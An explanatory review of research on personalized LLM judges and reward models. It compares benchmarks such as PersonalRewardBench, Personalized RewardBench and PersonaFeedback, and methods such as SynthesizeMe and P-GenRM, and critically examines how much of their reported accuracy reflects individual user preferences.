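Kirk and colleagues also measured how consistent people are, which limits how well any judge can do. Each participant talked to four models, rated the conversations and ranked them. Participants ranked their highest-rated conversation first 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o read the same conversations along with each participant's demographics, self-description and stated wishes, and picked the participant's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was therefore about a third of the way from guessing to the participants' own consistency.

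Some of the shortfall came from position bias. GPT-4o ranked the conversation shown first as best 33.8% of the time and the one shown last 15.0%, while people only slightly favored the one shown last. Yet GPT-4o's overall scores for the four models correlated with people's scores at 0.99.

### Past choices and spoken reasons

A user's past choices seem to help more than demographics. On a harder selection of PRISM comparisons reported in *P-GenRM*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.0% with no user information, 53.0% with demographics and 56.2% with the user's past choices. The 70B version scored 54.0%, 54.2% and 57.1%.

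*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) added people's own explanations of their choices. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option, then explained their choices aloud while watching a replay of their work. The judge received one to eight of a person's earlier choices, with or without the explanations, and predicted that person's verdicts on new pairs.

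Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved most with eight examples and explanations, from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. He et al. picked this setting out of 64, so its gains probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The average gains across all settings, which included four models, were 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 points on helpfulness. Records of clicks and reading times, which are easier to collect than explanations, often made predictions worse.

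Examples from the right person worked better than examples from someone else by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so part of the gain was personal. But on average the judges did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts the person's most common label. A personalized judge is most needed when a person disagrees with the consensus, and in those cases the judges predicted the person's label 37% of the time on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness, compared with 33% for choosing at random among three labels.

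### Turning choices into written criteria

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SenseJudge*, convert past choices into criteria before judging. Their method has four steps:

1. A person picks the better answer in ten pairs from one category, such as writing or math.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes a statement for each pair explaining why someone might have made that choice.
3. The judge applies each statement to all ten pairs. The method then tries every combination of statements, with each statement casting one vote, and keeps the combination that best reproduces the person's choices.
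4. On a new pair, the judge gives one verdict for each statement in that combination, and the majority decides.

The third step matters because a single choice has many possible explanations. "Prefers brief answers" and "prefers a friendly tone" might both explain why Ben picked one answer, but only the first may fit his other nine choices. But ten pairs are a small sample. Ten statements can form 1,023 combinations, so one combination may fit the ten choices well by luck.

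Li and colleagues tested the method on three annotators who each judged the same 1,000 pairs in eight categories. Across four open-weight judges from 2024 and 2025, average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 70.7%. The gain was much larger than o3's from PRISM profiles and required only ten choices per category.

It is not clear how much of the gain came from knowing the person. The judges in the comparison received no criteria and did not vote, so criteria that suit everyone, or voting alone, might have produced some of the improvement. The results by category give a reason to suspect this. The average gain was 10.1 points for logic and 7.4 for math, where people should mostly agree on which answer is correct, but 7.9 for creative writing and only 4.4 for role-play. The method also made at least one judge more stable, as Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict in both orders 68% of the time instead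 of 60%. Giving each judge another annotator's criteria, as He and colleagues did with examples, would separate the personal part of the gain from the rest.

### Evidence from newer models

The judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models have had similar results on related tasks. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) used Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small to predict survey answers. The models did not always beat simple methods based on how similar the questions were in meaning.

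*Necessary for What?* (November 2026) found that adding people's demographics to the prompt did little to improve predictions of their individual answers. It did improve comparisons between groups, but the differences the models produced depended more on the demographic label than on the individual respondent. A judge told that Ben is a nurse may therefore apply its general idea of nurses to him. Earlier answers from the same person are more informative. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found that simulated respondents given only demographic profiles clustered around the most common answer, and that adding a person's answers to other survey questions made them more varied and individual.

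*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) used gpt-6-luna to judge answers for 1,050 simulated students and repeated the comparisons with a second model. The two judges agreed on which style of answer suited a student best in 79% of cases, so the results depend only partly on the choice of judge. But two models can agree because they make the same assumptions about a student, and the study had no real students whose choices could show whether the judges were right.

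## How benchmarks establish what one user prefers

To measure how well a judge serves an individual, a researcher needs to know which answers that individual prefers. Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) point out in *ExPerT* that only the person who wrote a prompt can reliably assess a personalized answer to it, and that researchers can't bring the same people back for every new study. Benchmarks therefore use a record of what the person did, or a substitute for the person.

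*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* builds PersonalRewardBench from votes people cast on chatbots' answers (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). For *Personalized RewardBench*, a model wrote one answer that met a user's requirements and one that ignored them (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). For *PersonaFeedback*, hired annotators chose on behalf of invented people (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* builds Pref-LaMP from the titles researchers gave their own papers (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025).

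| Benchmark | The right answer is | Who decided | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench | The answer the user preferred | The user | 18,043 pairs, about 850 users |
| Personalized RewardBench | The answer written to meet the user's rubric | A model, guided by the user's explanation of the question | 2,830 pairs, one per user |
| PersonaFeedback | The answer that best suits a persona | A majority of nine annotators | 8,298 pairs, 200 personas |
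| Pref-LaMP | The title the author used | The user | About 49 pairs for each of 611 users |

Some widely used benchmarks involve no real users. According to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), two of them define a user by the quality the user cares about, and a third defines each user as a mix of existing reward models. These benchmarks have exact answer keys, so they can test whether a method recovers a preference that researchers defined, but not whether real people have preferences of that kind.

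### Votes the user cast

Ryan and colleagues started with votes from Chatbot Arena and ratings from PRISM. They turned each set of rated PRISM answers into pairs, dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings, and then filtered both datasets in three steps.

| Pairs remaining (users) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
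| Requests on which reasonable people might differ, according to GPT-4o-mini | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which five LLM judges did not all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The great advantage of this benchmark is that its labels are first-person, but the filtering changes what a score on it means.

Ryan and colleagues removed pairs on which all five judges agreed because either the pairs were too easy or the user had picked a nonsensical answer. Removing the easy pairs lowers the score of any judge that resembles those five. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the five, scored 56.7% on the Chatbot Arena pairs and 54.4% on the PRISM pairs without information about the user. These scores are close to chance partly because of the filter, so they don't show how often a judge without that information is wrong on ordinary requests.

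The stated reason for the filter implies that it also removed pairs on which the user disagreed with all five judges. Some of those votes were surely mistakes, but others came from people with unusual tastes, who need a personalized judge most. If all five judges had preferred the long necklace answer, the filter would have discarded Ben's vote for the short one. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues instead look for cases in which an individual's choice overrode the community's consensus, and use them to derive six factors for assessing personalized answers. This method would keep Ben's vote, but it will also collect mistakes.

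The benchmark also has little data on each person. The median Chatbot Arena user has seven preference pairs. Ryan and colleagues reserved the most recent 30% of each user's pairs for testing, which leaves about two for the median user. Results averaged over many users can show that one method is better than another, but two pairs are too few to show whether a judge works for a particular user.

### Answers written to meet or miss a rubric

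Personalized RewardBench (Ma et al., April 2026) takes its questions from the *LaMP-QA* dataset, which Salemi and Zamani (2025) assembled from posts in which people asked a question and explained it at greater length. The person's earlier posts serve as the profile. The rubric consists of key points from the person's own explanation of the current question, as *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes. A typical rubric has about five points.

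For each of the 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words. Both prompts included the question and ten relevant earlier posts. One prompt described the rubric items as things the user expected, and the other described them as things the user did not expect and the model should avoid.

One user asked, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric included communication with the supervisor, a comparison of the proposed methods and the effect on productivity. The chosen answer recommended talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer advised moving the research toward a more interesting discipline and didn't discuss telling the supervisor.

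The table shows how often some of the judges preferred the answer that met the rubric.

| Judge | What it knew about the user | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B reward model | Nothing | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | Nothing | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2-20B reward model | Nothing | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nothing | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
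| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nothing | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Nothing | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rubric and earlier posts | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Ma and colleagues deliberately left user profiles out of the judges' input, since most reward models have never been trained to read a user's history. They present the best score without the rubric, 75.94%, as evidence that leading reward models struggle with personalization. But without profiles, the judges had nothing to personalize with. Their scores measure how often a judge can guess the user's requirements from the question alone, or pick the right answer because it is better in general.

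The last two rows show the difference between knowing a person's criteria and applying them. With the rubric, the same model's error rate fell from about one pair in four to one or two in a hundred. Qwen2.5-32B, a weaker model, could also apply the rubrics. It scored every answer from 0 to 2 on each point of its rubric, and its preference matched the human annotators' ratings on 97.5% of the pairs. It contradicted them on only nine pairs, and most of the other mismatches were ties.

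These rubrics were unusually easy to apply, however, because the model had written one answer to cover the listed points and the other to avoid them. The judge mainly had to check which points appeared. A judge that can do this may still have trouble with a criterion such as "brief but not curt".

When Ma and colleagues gave the judges the users' earlier posts without a rubric, average accuracy fell below the level reached with no information about the user. They then trained a planner, a model that reads the question and the earlier posts and predicts the rubric, on about 24,000 other questions from LaMP-QA. With the predicted rubrics, the judges recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded that level, but they remained far less accurate than with the true rubrics. The earlier posts therefore contained some useful information that the judges did not extract without the predicted rubrics.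 Part of the remaining gap may be unavoidable, because earlier posts may not reveal what someone wants to know this time.

User history helped some judges and harmed others. Ma and colleagues trained five types of reward model on other data, with and without a summary of each user's history. The summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for models built on Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it in 10 of 15 for those built on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

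### Do the two answers differ only in personal fit?

Ma and colleagues say that the chosen and rejected answers differ only in how well they suit the user. Their own human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, don't quite support this. The ranges below cover the three subject areas.

| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
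| Helpfulness | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |
| Fit with the rubric | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |

The difference in rubric fit is by far the largest, but the rejected answers were also somewhat worse in every other respect. A judge that knows nothing about the user can use these other differences to pick the preferred answer. In the PhD example, the user asked whether to tell the supervisor, and the rejected answer never addresses this, so most readers would prefer the other answer without knowing anything about the user.

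Ma and colleagues say that user-blind judges beat guessing because personal rubrics overlap with what people generally want. They attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to preferences specific to the individual. Such preferences probably explain some of the gap, but a better user-blind judge might close part of it by noticing more of the differences that matter to people in general.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether style reveals the right answer. Simple classifiers that saw only common function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. That is well above 50% and better than some of the reward models did, although the classifiers had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark itself. Ma and colleagues nonetheless take the result as evidence against a shortcut. A second check, in which another model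 rewrote all the answers in different words, is more reassuring. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so they were mostly responding to content.

None of the users saw the answers, which is a more basic limitation. Five annotators divided the pairs and rated how well each answer met the rubric. Ma and colleagues had answers rewritten when the annotators found them unsatisfactory, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The 97.5% figure is therefore agreement between the judge and people who applied the same rubric, on pairs that people had already screened. It doesn't show that the judge agreed with the users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agree only moderately about the quality of personalized answers, and concludes that the user concerned should ideally be the judge.

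LaMP-QA's rubrics come from the users' own explanations, which makes them much better evidence of what a user wants than a job title. But they mostly list topics to cover, and two users could explain a question in the same words and still want answers of different lengths. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also notes that every LaMP-QA question belongs to a different user, who has a history but no recorded preferences between answers. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a judge follows one person's preferences across questions.

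### Annotators who choose for an invented person

For PersonaFeedback, Tao and colleagues expanded 20 real user profiles into 1,700 personas and selected 200 for the benchmark. Each persona includes a job, a personality type, habits and interests. Models wrote answers from prompts that included all the relevant parts of a persona, hid most of it, or left it out. Nine annotators chose the answer that best suited the persona and was most helpful, and the majority's choice became the answer key.

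Judges normally see the persona too, because Tao and colleagues wanted to test whether a model can use a description of a person, separately from whether it can infer one. GPT-4.1 had the highest overall accuracy in their 2025 tests, at 80.0%. On questions written for a particular persona, it scored 90.6% on easy pairs, 76.5% on medium ones and 69.1% on hard ones. Reasoning models such as o3-mini did about equally well. These scores are much lower than those of judges with a rubric on Personalized RewardBench, presumably because a rubric lists what the answer should contain, while a judge given only a persona, such as a nurse who likes hiking, has to infer what that person would want.

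Scores on the easy pairs may overstate how well judges use the persona. Tao and colleagues had a reward model rate the verbosity of each answer. The correct answer was the more verbose one in 84% of the easy pairs written for a persona, compared with 61% of the hard pairs, so a judge with a strong length bias could do well on the easy pairs without reading the persona.

When Tao and colleagues replaced the persona with relevant excerpts from the user's stored data, models did about as well as they did with no personal information. Raw profiles had a similar result on Personalized RewardBench. In one example, a user from northeast China asked what to eat after skiing, and the system retrieved notes about a weight-loss diet but nothing about where the user lived.

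The benchmark's handling of disagreement limits what it can show about individuals. Tao and colleagues dropped medium and hard candidates if the annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.4 or less. Kappa normally describes a whole set of items, but if they computed it for each pair, with chance agreement at 50%, the rule keeps a pair only when at least eight of the nine annotators agree, since a vote of seven to two gives a kappa of 0.22. The answer key would then be a strong consensus about what a type of person would want. If Ana and Ben were both 34-year-old nurses with the same hobbies, the key would give them the same answer. If the annotators had split over which necklace answer suited such a nurse, the question would not be in the benchmark.

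### Titles the user wrote

In Pref-LaMP, the user is a researcher, the prompt is a paper's abstract, and the preferred answer is the title the researcher gave the paper. The rejected answer is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. Rezk and colleagues first used titles written by a language model as the rejected answers, but simple classifiers could recognize them.

Because the dataset contains the title the person wrote, a researcher can have a model write a new one and compare the two. A set of votes doesn't allow this, since nobody has voted on the new answer. But people don't always want to read what they would write themselves, and co-authors or editors may have shaped the original title.

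The pairs are also a weak test of personal taste. A judge can often reject the wrong title because it describes a different paper, without knowing anything about the author's style. Consistent with this, a reward model trained on everyone's pairs together ranked 85.0% of them correctly, and none of the personalized reward models did better.

### Does accuracy on pairs lead to better answers?

Developers want accurate reward models mainly because they expect such models to lead to better answers. Ma and colleagues tested this with six scalar reward models. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In another, it supplied the reward for training Qwen2.5-0.5B. Qwen2.5-32B then scored the resulting answers against the users' rubrics.

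The ranking of the six reward models on Personalized RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in the best-of-16 test and 0.37 with their ranking after training. Rankings from the two parts of PersonalRewardBench had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of performance in use, which is too strong, because two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. In response to the worry about sample size, they note that each accuracy is based on about a thousand pairs, which makes each model's accuracy precise but doesn't increase the number of models.

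Accuracy on the benchmark was only loosely connected to results in the two tests. InternLM2-7B had the best results in both tests and was also among the most accurate on the benchmark. But InternLM2-1.8B, the least accurate of the six reward models, came second in both. After training with either of two other reward models, the language model met the users' rubrics less well on average than before training. Such failures were more likely because Ma and colleagues had switched off the usual penalty for moving far from the original model.

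Rezk and colleagues examined the same question in December 2025 using reward-guided decoding, a method that applies a reward model while the answer is being written. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the system takes the most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

log π(token) + λ × r(token)

where π is the probability that the language model gives the token, r is the personalized reward for the text including that token, and λ sets the strength of the reward. This lets many users share one language model, whereas reinforcement learning would require a separate version for each.

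Rezk and colleagues define policy accuracy to test whether the combined system still favors what the user likes. They add up the combined scores over every token in each of two existing answers and count how often the user's preferred answer gets the higher total. The table shows some of their results for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on a dataset of summaries with simple differences in style.

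| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE (personalized) | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg (personalized) | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| One model for all users | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL (personalized) | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF (personalized) | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| None (language model alone) | | 64.6% |

LoRE kept nearly all of its accuracy, while MPU-Avg fell almost to chance. Across language models of different sizes, the two measures had a Kendall's tau of 0.08 to 0.31. Ignoring ties, two methods were in the same order on both measures only 54% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On PRISM, tau was 0.17 to 0.29. Each correlation covers only about eight methods, so none is precise. The main PRISM results used one test pair per user. The reward model trained on everyone's data was 77.9% accurate on those pairs and 64.5% accurate on the full test set, and it was the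 most accurate in both cases.

Policy accuracy is still measured on answers that already exist. On Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues could also compare newly written titles with the real ones, using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 100. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the scores were almost the same for two reward models whose accuracy on pairs differed by almost 20 points: 45.96 for the one with 85.0% accuracy and 45.97 for LoRE, with 65.6%. Showing the language model similar examples of the author's past preferences, with no reward model, gave a better score of 48.9.

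They also show that using a reward model to evaluate output it guided can hide this problem. The reward model trained on everyone's data scored guided titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although its guidance had raised the ROUGE-1 score only from 45.5 to 46.0.

The result may not extend to every use of a reward model. Reward-guided decoding requires scores for unfinished text, which most reward models were not trained on, while best-of-N scores complete answers. This mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, because Rezk and colleagues found similar problems with a reward model designed to score unfinished text. ROUGE-1 is also a crude measure, since an author might be happy with a title that uses different words.

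### Do individual users rank models differently?

Votes can also show which models a person prefers overall. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each user's ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation between the individual and overall rankings was 0.04 using Bradley-Terry scores. They conclude that a global leaderboard is misleading for most users.

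Another analysis by Gârbacea and colleagues gives strong reason to doubt that users' preferences are unrelated to the global ranking. They also ranked the models for each user with Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts two competitors' scores after each result. Based on the same votes, these rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the global ranking. If the preferences were unrelated to it, this correlation should also have been near zero. They suggest that Elo smooths individual preferences toward the aggregate, but they computed each user's ratings from that user's votes alone. With few votes, such ratings stay close to their common starting value of 1,000, which would not by itself make them resemble the global ranking.

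A more likely explanation is that Bradley-Terry scores are very unstable with so few votes. Each user asked 59 different questions on average, and there were 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's comparisons. A model that won all six has no finite score in a plain Bradley-Terry fit, and a single vote can move a model far up or down the ranking.

A simple calculation shows how much difference noise alone could make. Suppose all 115 users had identical tastes, and the models' true chances of beating a typical opponent had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With six votes per model, chance gives each observed win rate an error of about 20 points. The expected correlation between one user's win rates and the true ones is then

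15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6

Even people who agreed completely would appear to disagree with the global ranking. If we assume the 15-point spread, the Elo figure of 0.43 is consistent with only moderate differences between users, and the Bradley-Terry figure of 0.04 provides little information about taste.

Gârbacea and colleagues report a narrow confidence interval for the Bradley-Terry average, from −0.01 to 0.10. The average over the 115 users is therefore precise, but any one user's ranking may still be unreliable. To test that, a researcher could randomly split each user's votes in half, make a ranking from each half, and check whether the two rankings agree with each other more than with the global ranking.

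There is some evidence that users really do differ in which models they prefer. Gârbacea and colleagues used the topics and writing style of people's questions to predict their personal ratings of the models. Compared with giving everyone the average ratings, the predictions had 35% less error for Elo ratings and 12% less for Bradley-Terry ratings. But they tested the predictor on only 18 users and chose its design using the same 18, so the gains are probably too high. The differences may also come from what users ask about rather than from their tastes. A programmer and a novelist may prefer different models because one model writes better code, even if they would agree about any particular answer.

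*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a useful control for judgments of individual answers. It scores a user's held-out pairs with three rewards: one fitted to that user, one fitted to a randomly chosen other user, and one fitted to everybody. If the user's own reward predicts their choices no better than the other user's does, the method has learned nothing specific to that user. If it beats the other user's reward but not the one fitted to everybody, the method has learned something about the user, but a developer would still do better to use the reward fitted to everybody.

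## Reward models that infer each user's criteria

Several research groups have tried to improve on a single reward fitted to everybody by building models that first infer what each user cares about. Most of these models take in a question, two answers and a few of the user's past choices. They use the choices to infer a persona, a short description of what the user seems to like, and turn it into weighted criteria. They then rate both answers on each criterion and add up the weighted ratings to score each answer.

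Ben would not have to tell such a model that he likes short answers. It could infer this from his choice of a two-sentence reply over a page of advice, then give brevity a large weight and score the short necklace answer higher. Models can already apply a clear rubric well, so the approach depends mainly on whether they infer the right one.

### Explaining past choices

SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues published alongside PersonalRewardBench in 2025, changes only the judge's prompt. It builds the prompt in three steps:

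1. A language model looks at some of the user's past comparisons, guesses which answer the user picked and explains the guess. The method throws away explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times with different selections and keeps the batch that best predicts choices it had set aside.
2. The model condenses the surviving explanations into a persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method tries ten selections of past choices and keeps the most useful one as examples for the judge.

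With the full prompt, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. The persona seems to have contributed little. The examples alone gave 62.0% and 57.8%, while the persona alone gave 53.7% and 53.8%, slightly worse than no information about the user. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained from a persona on Chatbot Arena, but the margin of error there is about four points. Raw examples may help more because they preserve details that a summary leaves out.

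### Training a model to write rubrics

*P-GenRM* (February 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, trains a model to carry out the whole process itself. The model writes a new persona and rubric for every question, because the same person may want brevity while driving and a more expressive style in casual conversation. Training starts from Llama 3.1 and has three stages.

The first stage is supervised. OpenAI's o3 receives a user's past choices and stated wishes and writes an evaluation chain, which consists of a persona, weighted criteria, marks for each answer and final scores. The team filters these chains and trains Llama to write similar ones.

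Most users never state their criteria, so in the second stage the model sees only a few past choices and has to infer the rest. It writes several chains for each comparison, and reinforcement learning makes the chains with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

R = 0.5 × process + 1 × outcome

The outcome reward is 1 if the answer the user preferred gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. For the process reward, an LLM judge scores the reasoning chain from 0 to 1 for how well it covers the user's stated criteria. A chain that reaches the right verdict with irrelevant criteria earns a total reward of 1, while one that names all the user's criteria but reaches the wrong verdict earns 0.5. If a user stated no criteria, a language model guesses some from their past choices, so the process reward only measures how closely one model's guesses match another's.

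In the third stage, the team gradually raises the share of hard negatives, which are comparisons where the rejected answer is hard to tell from the preferred one. The process reward no longer applies.

After supervised training alone, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 66.8% on Chatbot Arena and 57.1% on PRISM. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 71.1% and 63.8%, and adding hard negatives raised them to 72.7% and 65.3%. Without the process reward, which checks the criteria themselves, reinforcement learning reached 70.2% and 62.7%, only about one point lower than with it.

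The same approach works with images. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) uses one model to explain why a user preferred certain images and a second to derive criteria from the explanations and score new images.

### Averaging over rubrics and similar users

Any single rubric may be a bad guess, so P-GenRM can write several for the same user and average the scores. It can also use data from similar users, which should help most when someone has made few choices.

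To find similar users, P-GenRM converts each persona and its criteria into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and groups the vectors into 50 clusters. Each cluster has a user prototype, which starts as the cluster's center. P-GenRM then adjusts the prototype so that, together with a user's past choices, it better predicts which answers the users in its cluster preferred. Penalties keep the prototype close to the center. For a new comparison, P-GenRM finds the prototype nearest to the user, selects the most similar users, and scores the answers again as if each of them had asked the question.

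If P-GenRM writes m rubrics for the user and consults n similar users, the final score of an answer is

score = (1/m) × (sum of the m scores for the user) + (1/n) × (sum of the n scores for similar users)

Suppose Ben picked two sentences about bicycles over a full page, a plain recipe over one with a long introduction, and a direct reply about train tickets over a vague one. P-GenRM might write two rubrics from these choices. The first gives brevity 50% of the weight, directness 30% and coverage 20%. The short necklace answer gets 9, 5 and 4 out of 10, for a weighted score of 6.8, and the long answer gets 2, 6 and 9, for 4.6. The second rubric is based on the possibility that Ben made the same choices because he likes practical content. It gives practical content 50% of the weight, tone 30% and brevity 20%, and the long answer scores higher, 6.7 to 5.9.

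| Source of the score | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, first rubric | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Ben, second rubric | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Average for Ben | 6.35 | 5.65 |
| First similar user | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Second similar user | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Average for similar users | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Final score | 12.35 | 11.15 |

The short answer wins, although one of Ben's rubrics and one of the similar users favored the long one. The two averages count equally, however many similar users there are. If the similar users had favored the long answer by more than 0.7 points on average, it would have won despite Ben's own rubrics.

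### Describing users with numbers

Older personalized reward models represent a user with numbers instead of a written rubric. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a few of the user's choices to estimate a hidden vector that represents the user's tastes. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input, so it can score the same answer differently for different users. The estimate is a probability distribution, which narrows as the user makes more choices.

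PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes that it learns from everyone's comparisons. Ben might be 80% one prototype and 20% another. To add a new user, PAL only has to estimate that user's percentages. Group preference optimization (GPO) trains a separate small network to predict a group's preferences on new answers from examples of the group's preferences. The tests below use a single user's choices instead of a group's.

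*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents PReF, which treats a user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base reward functions. Much of its testing used simulated users with preferences built from seven attributes, which probably suited a method based on weighted sums.

These methods need little computation for a new user, but nobody can tell by inspecting a hidden vector that the method inferred a preference for bluntness when the user prefers brevity.

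### Results on real votes

*P-GenRM* compares these methods on the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, which contains only comparisons on which a panel of LLM judges disagreed. All the models in the table use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Method | Whose past choices it sees | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Nobody's | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe | The user's | 61.1% | 54.7% |
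| PAL | The user's | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| GPO | The user's | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL | The user's | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled labels | Nobody's | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| The same with SynthesizeMe | The user's | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | The user's | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics and 8 similar users | The user's and similar users' | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | Similar users' | 66.9% | 57.7% |

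Most of the gain over prompting comes from pooled training. The Bradley-Terry model uses no information about the individual, but it beats the prompted judge by 10.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 11.2 on PRISM. P-GenRM without averaging adds another 5.5 and 2.1 points. The benchmark probably exaggerates the first gain because it excludes the pairs on which prompted judges are most reliable.

VPL, PAL and GPO all scored well below the pooled model, partly because they had less data to learn from. A pooled model can use votes from people who voted only once or twice. In the Chatbot Arena training data that Ryan and colleagues used, only 4,169 of 23,025 comparisons came from users with enough votes for SynthesizeMe to write a prompt. The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. VPL was the strongest of several methods that represent users with numbers in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*,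 but the preferred answer in that test was the one closer in wording to a text the user had written.

Averaging improved P-GenRM by about three points, and most of the gain came from generating more rubrics for the same user. With 32 rubrics and no similar users, it scored 75.6% and 67.7%, almost the same as the best combination. Including 16 similar users instead of eight lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%, presumably because the additional users were less similar.

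The team also tested P-GenRM on users who were not in its training data. Reward models used three items from each LaMP-QA user's history to rank six language models by how well their answers met users' rubrics, with a separate ranking for each of three subject areas. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.52 for the original Llama model and 0.62 for the larger Qwen3-235B. The lead over Qwen is equivalent to swapping two neighboring models in one of the three rankings.

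### How much of the gain is personal

P-GenRM's advantage over the pooled model is probably real, since it is about two standard errors on Chatbot Arena and two and a half on PRISM. But the advantage may not come entirely from information about the user. P-GenRM also reasons in writing, which it learned to do from o3, and it learned from the same pooled votes through its outcome reward. Training the same model without users' past choices would show how much of the advantage comes from those choices, but the team reports no such comparison.

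The last row of the table is better evidence of a personal signal. When P-GenRM used only the choices of eight similar users, its accuracy fell by 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 on PRISM. The user's own history therefore contains information that similar users' histories lack. However, these drops overstate how much a user's own history helps, because someone else's history can also mislead the model. On PRISM, P-GenRM did worse with similar users' histories than the pooled model did with none.

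Asking o3 to infer a persona and a rubric raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 69.1% on Chatbot Arena and from 56.3% to 63.9% on PRISM. Because the team did not train o3 on these votes, the gains also suggest a signal specific to the user, though some of the improvement may come from writing any rubric.

The effect of the number of past choices is harder to interpret. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM scored 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. If each choice simply added evidence about the user, accuracy should rise more smoothly. With one choice, P-GenRM could have matched the pooled model's 67% by ignoring that choice, so the low scores may partly reflect a problem in training. Ryan and colleagues found a steadier improvement with SynthesizeMe, about 0.8 points per additional choice.

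The strongest evidence against a recoverable personal signal comes from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (November 2026). Its method splits a reward into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one user:

r(user, x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + δ)

Here e(x, y) is a vector that an existing reward model computes for question x and answer y. The columns of V are a few directions along which answers can be better or worse, w holds the weights that everyone shares, and δ is the difference between the user's weights and the shared ones. With δ set to zero, the model scores answers the same way for every user, so comparing it with the full model shows how much the personal part adds.

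On Community Alignment, a large preference dataset, removing the personal part of the reward model (δ) changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The test used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. Restricting it to users with at least 250 comparisons made no difference, nor did removing the penalty that keeps δ small. On PRISM, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about as well as a reward fitted to another user.

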